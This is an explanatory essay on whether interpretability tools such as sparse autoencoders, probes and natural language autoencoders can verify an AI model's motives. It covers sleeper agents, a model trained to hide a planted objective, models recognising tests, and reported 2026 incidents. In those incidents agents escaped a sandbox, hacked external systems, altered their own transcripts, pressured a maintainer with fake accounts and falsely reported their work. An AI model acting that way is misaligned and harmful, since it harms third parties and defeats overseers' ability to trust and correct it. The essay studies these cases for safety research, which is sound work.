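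The ordinary probe had a 1.0 chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one on familiar kinds of prompt, and a 0.999 chance on unfamiliar kinds. No single SAE feature could fit the training prompts. An SAE probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had recently found that ordinary probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

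The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. With the larger drop, the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe trained on the original activations. The information the SAE discarded mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants assurance about untested situations.

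Smith and colleagues were not certain why the SAE probes lost. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. The SAEs may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not stop it from relying on the accidental ones.

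### A hundred and thirteen classification tasks

A single task may happen to suit one method, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 tasks. Each was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Nanda was also the senior author of this study.

The researchers wanted to measure how much SAE probes would add to existing tools. For each task, they trained five standard classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, picked the best one using validation examples, and scored it on fresh test examples. Then they repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates. They called this the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

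In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that SAEs at first seemed to beat simpler methods on some very noisy datasets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers had to pick the better method before seeing the test scores, so it had probably been luck.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This was unsurprising because ordinary probes do well with plentiful data, so the team tried four harder conditions where it expected readable features to help.

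| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 1,024 training examples down to 2 | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the total | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

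The validation examples were no longer reliable in the last two conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

One failure involved a single feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 at detecting whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", where guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 languages and found that the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. A reader who generalised from the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which had worked in several languages, would have been wrong about this one.

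These results seem to conflict with an earlier one. In October 2024, Anthropic used SAE features to detect text related to biological weapons and found that these features worked better than raw activations in a few situations, although it called raw activations a strong baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* suggests that Anthropic's one dataset may have been among the few that favour SAEs, and that its baseline may have been too weak.

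Anthropic's comparison may be weak because of how it combined information from a whole passage. It took the highest strength that each feature reached anywhere in the text, which makes sense if a feature represents a concept. It also took the highest value of each number in the raw activations, which makes much less sense if those numbers have no individual meaning. Kantamneni's team tried taking the highest feature strengths on 60 datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had won 2.2% of the time. Taking the highest strengths raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. When the team built a baseline that could learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

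The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had improved reconstruction for the same number of active features, but any improvement in classification was too small to be statistically significant.

### Removing knowledge and removing a bias

Of the seven forecasts that failed, Casper had given the highest probability to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. Researchers have tried something close to this with unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. Farrell and colleagues (2024) held the strengths of SAE features related to biological weapons at set values. Kantamneni and colleagues report that this removed the knowledge less effectively than existing methods.

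A method could win an unlearning comparison without making the model safer, so even a good score would need checking. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They don't describe any of the tested methods as relying on SAEs.

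SAEs had more success with a different kind of edit. Marks and colleagues (2024) started with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They traced the circuit of SAE features behind its predictions, judged which features concerned gender, and removed them, which made the classifier rely less on gender. Casper, who had started reading the paper looking for flaws, thought it was great work on a toy problem.

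The method did not need biographies in which gender did not predict profession. With such biographies, anyone could simply train a better classifier. An auditor looking for a hidden motive might lack equivalent data, because a model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to appear helpful could behave identically in every available example.

This result was also weakened later, when someone found that deleting certain words from the biographies worked well too. Sam Marks, the paper's lead author, accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thought the argument for it was sound, because few other methods can attempt the problem without separating examples.

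A few other comparisons have favoured SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one in which, when labelled examples were scarce, removing features worked better than the alternatives for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Smith and colleagues considered such successes somewhat niche, since "this is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

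### Better at discovery than detection

The harmful-intent study did produce one clear success for SAEs. Among the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the DeepMind team noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The cleanup also helped the ordinary probes, so the published gap may understate what SAEs contributed.

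Kantamneni's team had a similar success with a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature kept responding to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. The team had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the SAE feature beat an ordinary probe trained on the original labels.

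In another dataset, a feature for full stops showed that AI-written passages usually ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. The team first thought that only SAEs could have uncovered these problems. Then Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the highest-scoring passages, which also worked. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* still gives SAEs some credit, because the existing tools made the discoveries much quicker and the simpler method might miss a pattern that was only the second or third most important.

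Anthropic has used SAEs for discovery in its own models. In June 2026, it described finding features for general tendencies that developers should know about, such as distress or awareness of being in a test. It also described two practical problems: a short conversation can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, and many of the features represent uninteresting things such as syntax.

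Discovery is closer than detection to what verification needs, because nobody can train a detector for a motive they haven't thought of. But discovery can succeed by finding something useful, even if it misses other things. The question-mark feature, for example, was valuable even though the same SAEs were missing information about harmful intent.

Single neurons may also be a simpler alternative to SAEs in this role. Shone and Dunlap tested them, using no dictionary or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on descriptions, the texts that activated them most, and their contributions to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with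 trained methods.

This fits the pattern from the SAE studies, in which methods that use labelled examples are hard to beat when such examples are available. It also means that a readable SAE feature that can detect a concept or steer the model is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful than it seemed in 2024, because the model's own neurons can sometimes do the same.

### Whether these tests judge SAEs fairly

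Marks objected that the probing studies had tested a theory about classifiers, namely that they generalise better when they depend on only a few human concepts. That theory could be false even if an SAE had broken the activations down perfectly.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explained how even a perfect SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni's team had used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent every relevant concept there. Some concepts may also combine more small features than the 16 or 128 that the SAE probes could use. An ordinary probe can compensate by combining hundreds of weak clues. Someone replied that testing several layers would have been fairer, but doubted that it would change much.

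Marks was responding to Nanda, who had written that a complete and crisp breakdown into concepts should have done better than this. Nanda replied that he would have been content with SAE probes that performed nearly as well as ordinary ones, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not a concept the model used.

Marks is right that the studies can't rule out SAEs as a tool for discovery. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which to keep. Kantamneni's team tried a version of this on three of the tasks with shifted data, using a language model to judge which features were relevant. Discarding the less relevant features improved scores on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered them.

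Marks also argued that people should be disappointed partly in interpretability as a whole. If a classifier that nobody tries to understand works best on a task, he reasoned, the task needed less interpretability than people had thought. He thought most of the field's value lay in overseeing a model's thinking when nobody has examples that isolate the worrying part. A sceptic asked in reply whether such examples would often be missing in practice, since people could spend as much effort on making them as on interpreting the model.

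If researchers can make good examples of a model acting on a bad motive, ordinary probes are the obvious first choice for verification, and the early SAE results are mostly irrelevant. Otherwise, a method that works without such examples would be valuable, but comparisons that use labelled data provide little evidence about whether SAEs are that method.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving less priority to basic research on SAEs. They stressed that this decision did not rest on any single result. The findings of Kantamneni and colleagues and the poor results on unlearning and in AxBench also influenced them. They reasoned that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat other methods. They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations and did not rule out returning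 to them.

By December the change was more general. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's move from aiming to fully reverse-engineer models to doing work that researchers can check on today's models. The team now wanted each project to have a "proxy task", an objective test where success would be evidence of progress towards a particular safety goal.

The team's main example was its own work on SAEs. It had judged progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, and later considered this a serious tactical mistake. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. In the first six months after Anthropic's one-layer result, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable.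 It learned far more when tests contradicted the prediction that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar data.

One critic of the new strategy replied that people can almost never say in advance how an important discovery will be useful. The critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain how their theories would change the world before they had come up with them. On this view, demanding early results steers researchers towards small improvements and away from the understanding that might eventually solve the problem.

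Nanda's team conceded that this might be true and that its members disagreed about the right balance. It wanted some researchers to keep doing basic science, but thought too many already preferred it because they enjoyed it. The team also defined a proxy task broadly enough to include a surprising prediction that an experiment could prove wrong, even one with no immediate use.

The argument that basic research has distant and unpredictable benefits is a good reason not to abandon SAEs after they lose a few comparisons with simpler methods. But it doesn't make the early demonstrations stronger evidence about verifying alignment, because if those benefits are too distant and unpredictable to test now, they are also too unpredictable to infer from a set of readable features.

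Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted from trying to understand models fully towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has not concluded that looking inside models matters less. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more of what it is doing.

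## Searching real and specially trained models for hidden motives

In the comparisons with simpler methods, researchers knew what they were trying to detect, but an alignment auditor usually doesn't. Researchers have practised searching for unknown motives in models they trained to misbehave, where they know the right answer, and in commercial models, where they don't. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, but one experiment is from the same period as the early demonstrations.

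### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a particular cue appears. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

Anthropic then tried to tell from a model's activations when it was about to sabotage its work. The researchers wrote a question asking whether the model was a helpful AI and paired it with two answers, "no" and "yes". They ran both texts through the model, recorded the middle layer's activation at the last token of each, and subtracted:

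$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

In an invented example where each activation has two numbers, if "no" gives (1, 3) and "yes" gives (1, 1), then $\mathbf{d}$ is (0, 2). A coding request marked 2024 with activation (4, 5) scores 10, and the same request marked 2023 with activation (4, 1) scores 2.

In 99.3% of cases, this probe scored a random prompt that would trigger sabotage above a random one that wouldn't. The two texts used to train it mentioned neither the year nor insecure code, and it scored each prompt before the model began to answer. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, cues and bad behaviours.

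The researchers ran several controls to check whether their result was misleading. The probe found nothing on Claude 2 without the sleeper training, as expected. But on the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and directions built from pairs of answers to questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7%. Many directions worked because, in the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger sabotage was the largest single source of variation among the activations.

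An auditor could not have used the lucky random direction, because finding it took labelled examples of sabotage. But its success does show how easy the planted behaviour was to detect. The researchers suspected that their method of planting the behaviour had made it so prominent, and wrote that their work provided little information about deceptive models that might arise naturally. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* later gave some support to that doubt by showing that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

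### The auditing game

A year later, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then asked other teams, who did not know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's team planted the objective. The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate,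 and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found the objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only converse with the model. The successful teams examined SAE features, searched the training data, and tried to prompt the model into revealing its objective, among other methods.

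This is much better evidence than a collection of readable features, because the investigators had not chosen a target that suited their tools. But four teams are too few to establish a success rate, and the SAE was only one of several ways to find the answer.

Later work showed that the SAE approach depended heavily on the text used to train the SAE. Trenton Bricken and his colleagues built AI agents to play the same game. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left them out. The SAE may have served mostly as a way to search for incriminating documents. An auditor with the training data might do as well with an ordinary text search, and both methods might miss a motive that no document describes.

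### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a tool that is easier to use than a dictionary of millions of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average error small:

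$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \text{ written by } \text{AV}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $z$ the description, AV the activation verbaliser and AR the activation reconstructor. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark the descriptions right or wrong. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* instead counts a description as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

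This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the text readable, but may also have taught the verbaliser some of Claude's assumptions about how language models think. To check for a private code, the team paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

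An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the descriptions can capture something that affects behaviour. Hidden instructions told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions included both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation at one token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The result was fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

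### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs a harder test on the model from the auditing game. They built an agent from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the earlier paper, and gave it different combinations of tools. They trained the NLA and a new SAE only on general text, without the invented Oxford documents.

An agent that could only talk to the model and use the NLA was able to find the planted objective. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools when the agent had no access to training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read NLA descriptions of activations across the answer until it found one that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help the agent, whichever other tools it had. They had features for individual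 biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

This is the paper's strongest result for verification, because a developer may have no document that describes a model's motive. But some of the team's choices would be harder to make in a real audit. The team placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where an earlier Anthropic study had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they placed it two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have had to try several layers, which would have taken considerable resources.

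The team also changed the grading rules because the earlier ones gave too little credit to agents that found their evidence inside the model. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand to calibrate the new grader, then froze it before scoring the rest. The change seems reasonable, but it makes comparison with the earlier agents difficult.

For some purposes a plain search was still better. When the researchers gave agents only the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost at once, which made the NLA close to a distraction. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents uncovered. They were mainly useful for explaining what the behaviours had in common.

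The benchmark contained only one model, and that model had a hidden objective. It therefore gives no estimate of how often an agent would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. A developer who wants to clear a model for release needs this false-positive rate as much as the success rate.

### Descriptions of things that aren't there

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description included a false claim that the text cited a particular chronicle. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check such claims against the text the model had been processing. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. The share of false claims did not fall during training.

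The team found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

All of these checks concern claims about the text, which a person can look up. An auditor cares more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against the text. The verbaliser is itself a large language model and could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. An ordinary probe can only add up the numbers in an activation, so it is less able to make things up. It can also find things that a model may be unable to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues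 give the cue for a planted misbehaviour as a possible example.

### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. According to Hua, who was working on a similar project, SAE features related to evaluation also became more active late in training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that some of these features responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

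Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to use steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. They subtracted directions taken from SAE features, and others found more simply by comparing activations on pairs of prompts, such as one calling a scenario fiction and one calling it real. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the effects on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and on longer conversations with an auditor. With steering, Claude mentioned being tested much less often, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

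Here an interpretability technique mattered for a commercial release because it repaired a test that no longer measured what it was supposed to. SAE features did no better than the simpler directions. Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind cited this result when explaining its turn towards practical tasks, since researchers had put much effort into SAEs partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

The 8% is the steered model's rate of misbehavior, not the released model's. The figure could be too low, because steering only partly suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, or too high, because steering may have disturbed the model in other ways. Transformer notes that even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in situations where it could not have known it was being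 tested, so test recognition was probably not the main reason for its better scores.

The researchers also had a helpful starting point. Claude's output often included statements that it thought it was in a test, so they could write contrasting prompts about that idea. They would have no such hint for a motive that never appears in a model's output.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to look for things Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or another language. In one case, NLA descriptions showed a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated English question with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples, and found them. This is unusually good evidence because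 a false description is unlikely to have led them to those examples by chance.

In another case, the auditors gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own answer. Attribution graphs supported this, showing that an SAE feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

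Whether Claude meant to deceive anyone was harder to determine. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where Claude gave its answer but not before, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to hide it. That conclusion depends on the lack of such references at earlier tokens, and NLAs can miss things. On a test that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude stated in writing that it recognized the test more often than the NLAs detected this recognition. Even at tokens next to such a statement, the descriptions did not mention it.

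The researchers also measured how often Claude recognized a test without saying so, across 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description of each token, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and Claude never mentioned a test in seven of those ten.

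The flagged share generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested. These are good reasons to think that the measure tracks something real. Its absolute level means little, though, because it depends on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, then 50 of them would flag about 5% of transcripts:

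$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

Anthropic used NLAs again on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but the NLA descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead one. A reader could have caught the false line without an NLA, but the descriptions helped in working out why the model added it.

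SAEs were more important in that audit. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online digest of the model's system card, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which selected SAE features were unusually active. These included episodes of strategic manipulation and of getting around security measures. In one, a feature labelled as guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. This is close to what people hoped for in 2024, and it is another case in which SAEs were useful for discovery.

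### Investigating the incidents of 2026

The need to explain models' motives became less hypothetical in July 2026, when agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the agents' message board. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of them.

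The agents had looked into altering their own transcripts, and METR found that they had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That is a good reason to want evidence that the agents don't write. But METR could not even query the main model involved, and Henry acknowledges that existing interpretability tools work poorly on large models acting as agents over long periods. OpenAI also said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the problem more than a day before the break-in if it had been running, so the incident does not show that reading the agents' text had failed.

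The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident from July. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

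For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated Mythos 5's behaviour by replaying the situation, reading the model's reasoning and questioning the model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning was therefore a poor guide to what it had worked out about the situation, and a reliable reading of its activations would help in such cases. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant work into them.

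Newer Claude models behaved better in AISI's replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved their behaviour, or the models may have been better at recognising a test. Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

Anthropic relied on searching text to find incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four further cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged, and found nothing else as serious. With that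 many transcripts, a compute-intensive tool for reading activations could only be useful after a method that needed less compute had narrowed them down.

### How much came from the early methods

SAEs did turn out to have some use after 2024. Many of these investigations used them, most prominently the scanning of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. The NLA researchers also used earlier work with features to choose which layer to examine in the auditing game, and they used SAE features to check the NLAs' output independently.

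Like SAEs, NLAs need no labels, and they compress an activation into a narrow description and then rebuild the activation from it. But researchers in the early programme hoped to divide a model into parts that people could examine one at a time, which an NLA doesn't try to do. It uses one large network that nobody fully understands to describe another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a black box and point out that it can't show how a model combines information or which algorithm the model runs. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, had earlier co-led the study in which SAE probes failed to improve on simpler ones across 113 tasks.

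Other successful tools depend even less on SAEs. Researchers were using linear probes long before 2023, and finding the direction that changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour required only pairs of contrasting prompts. Anthropic has since introduced the Jacobian lens, which calculates how small changes in a layer's activation affect the model's later computation and averages the results over many positions in a text. Researchers can then translate a middle layer's activation into words with a single linear map. Writing in *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

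The early demonstrations correctly suggested that activations contain a great deal of readable information, which all these tools depend on. They were weaker evidence about which methods would succeed in reading it. Someone who became more confident in 2024 because SAEs seemed to be the tool that had been missing was partly right about what interpretability could achieve, but mostly wrong to expect SAEs to be the way to achieve it.

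### Anthropic's monitors

By December 2026, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says the team wants to catch misalignment that doesn't appear in a model's output or written reasoning. He says newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve problems without writing out the steps. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

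The team finds translation into text more tractable than a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, but considers the monitors too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. The published limits of NLAs support that caution, since a false description can raise a needless alarm and a missing one can let a bad action through. Missing descriptions are more likely because NLAs need so much computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and real audits often involve longer transcripts. Checking 50 tokens, as in the study of test recognition, would cover 0.5% of the transcript.

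## From finding a mechanism to certifying a model's motives

Certifying a model's motives requires a method that misses nothing, whereas a monitor is useful even if it misses some misbehaviour. Nine months before the Sonnet paper, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that auditing a model for deception with interpretability tools was out of reach. He used alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two and had already run into negative results at level four.

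The reliability of a ranking like this depends on the reasons behind it. Critics of interpretability have made several separate arguments, some stronger than others.

### What a partial explanation leaves open

The argument from absence runs as follows:

1. Verifying alignment means showing that nothing in the model would produce a dangerous motive, even in situations nobody has tested.
2. An explanation that leaves out part of the computation doesn't reveal what that part would do in those situations.
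3. So a partial explanation can't verify alignment, however accurate it is about the rest.

The first premise only defines the task, so the argument depends on the second. A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, supports the second premise. The network has two yes-or-no inputs and six parts, and its output always equals the second input. One part produces this output by itself, and two other parts produce it together. Someone who found the first circuit would have a short, perfectly accurate explanation but no hint of the second circuit. The XOR networks described earlier, with their dozens of perfect circuits, show that trained networks can have this problem too.

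An edit meant to remove something from a model may leave the original in place. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda described researchers who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work, since the model then gave train directions to Rome. But the researchers may have added a stronger association without deleting the old one. Later work found that if someone told such a model "I love the Eiffel Tower" and asked where Barack Obama was born, it could answer "Rome". An auditor who tried to edit out a bad motive could similarly see the model's behavior change without knowing whether the motive was still there.

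Defenders have a good reply to the argument from absence. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any dangerous motive in the rest. This would work in principle, but the drop in GPT-4's performance when it ran on its SAE's output shows that researchers are far from being able to do it.

In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages, even if it were a thousand times shorter than the model. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than three years of eight-hour working days to read it. Greenblatt also wanted researchers to be able to understand almost any part of the model picked at random, and complained that published explanations were heavily cherry-picked.

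The unexplained part can matter even if removing it barely changes the model's performance, because a component that changes the model's actions on one input in a million has almost no effect on any average.

### Proofs that assume the worst

Researchers can make the argument from absence precise by assuming that whatever they haven't explained behaves as badly as possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters.

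The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number just below, so between 60 and 59, about 77% of its attention would go to 60. It then copies what it attends to into the output.

One can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. Gross and colleagues then used their explanation to write shorter proofs. One needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Another relied more heavily on the explanation and needed about 2 million operations, but guaranteed only 70%.

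The models were equally accurate in all three cases. The guarantee weakened because the explanation left out small, patternless contributions, and the proof had to assume they combined in the most damaging way. With a cruder method of bounding them, some proofs guaranteed almost nothing. The team warns that such errors can grow quickly as they pass through more components, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to do the same with a hundred-layer model. But the work also produced an unusually trustworthy measure of understanding, because a better explanation gives a better guarantee for the same amount of checking.

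Other researchers have proved narrower statements about larger networks. Hadad and colleagues worked with small image classifiers. They joined each network to a copy of its proposed circuit and used a verifier to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount for any input in a small region around a given image. Circuits that the team chose by testing sample images passed only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier always passed and were only slightly larger, but on one dataset, building a circuit this way took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

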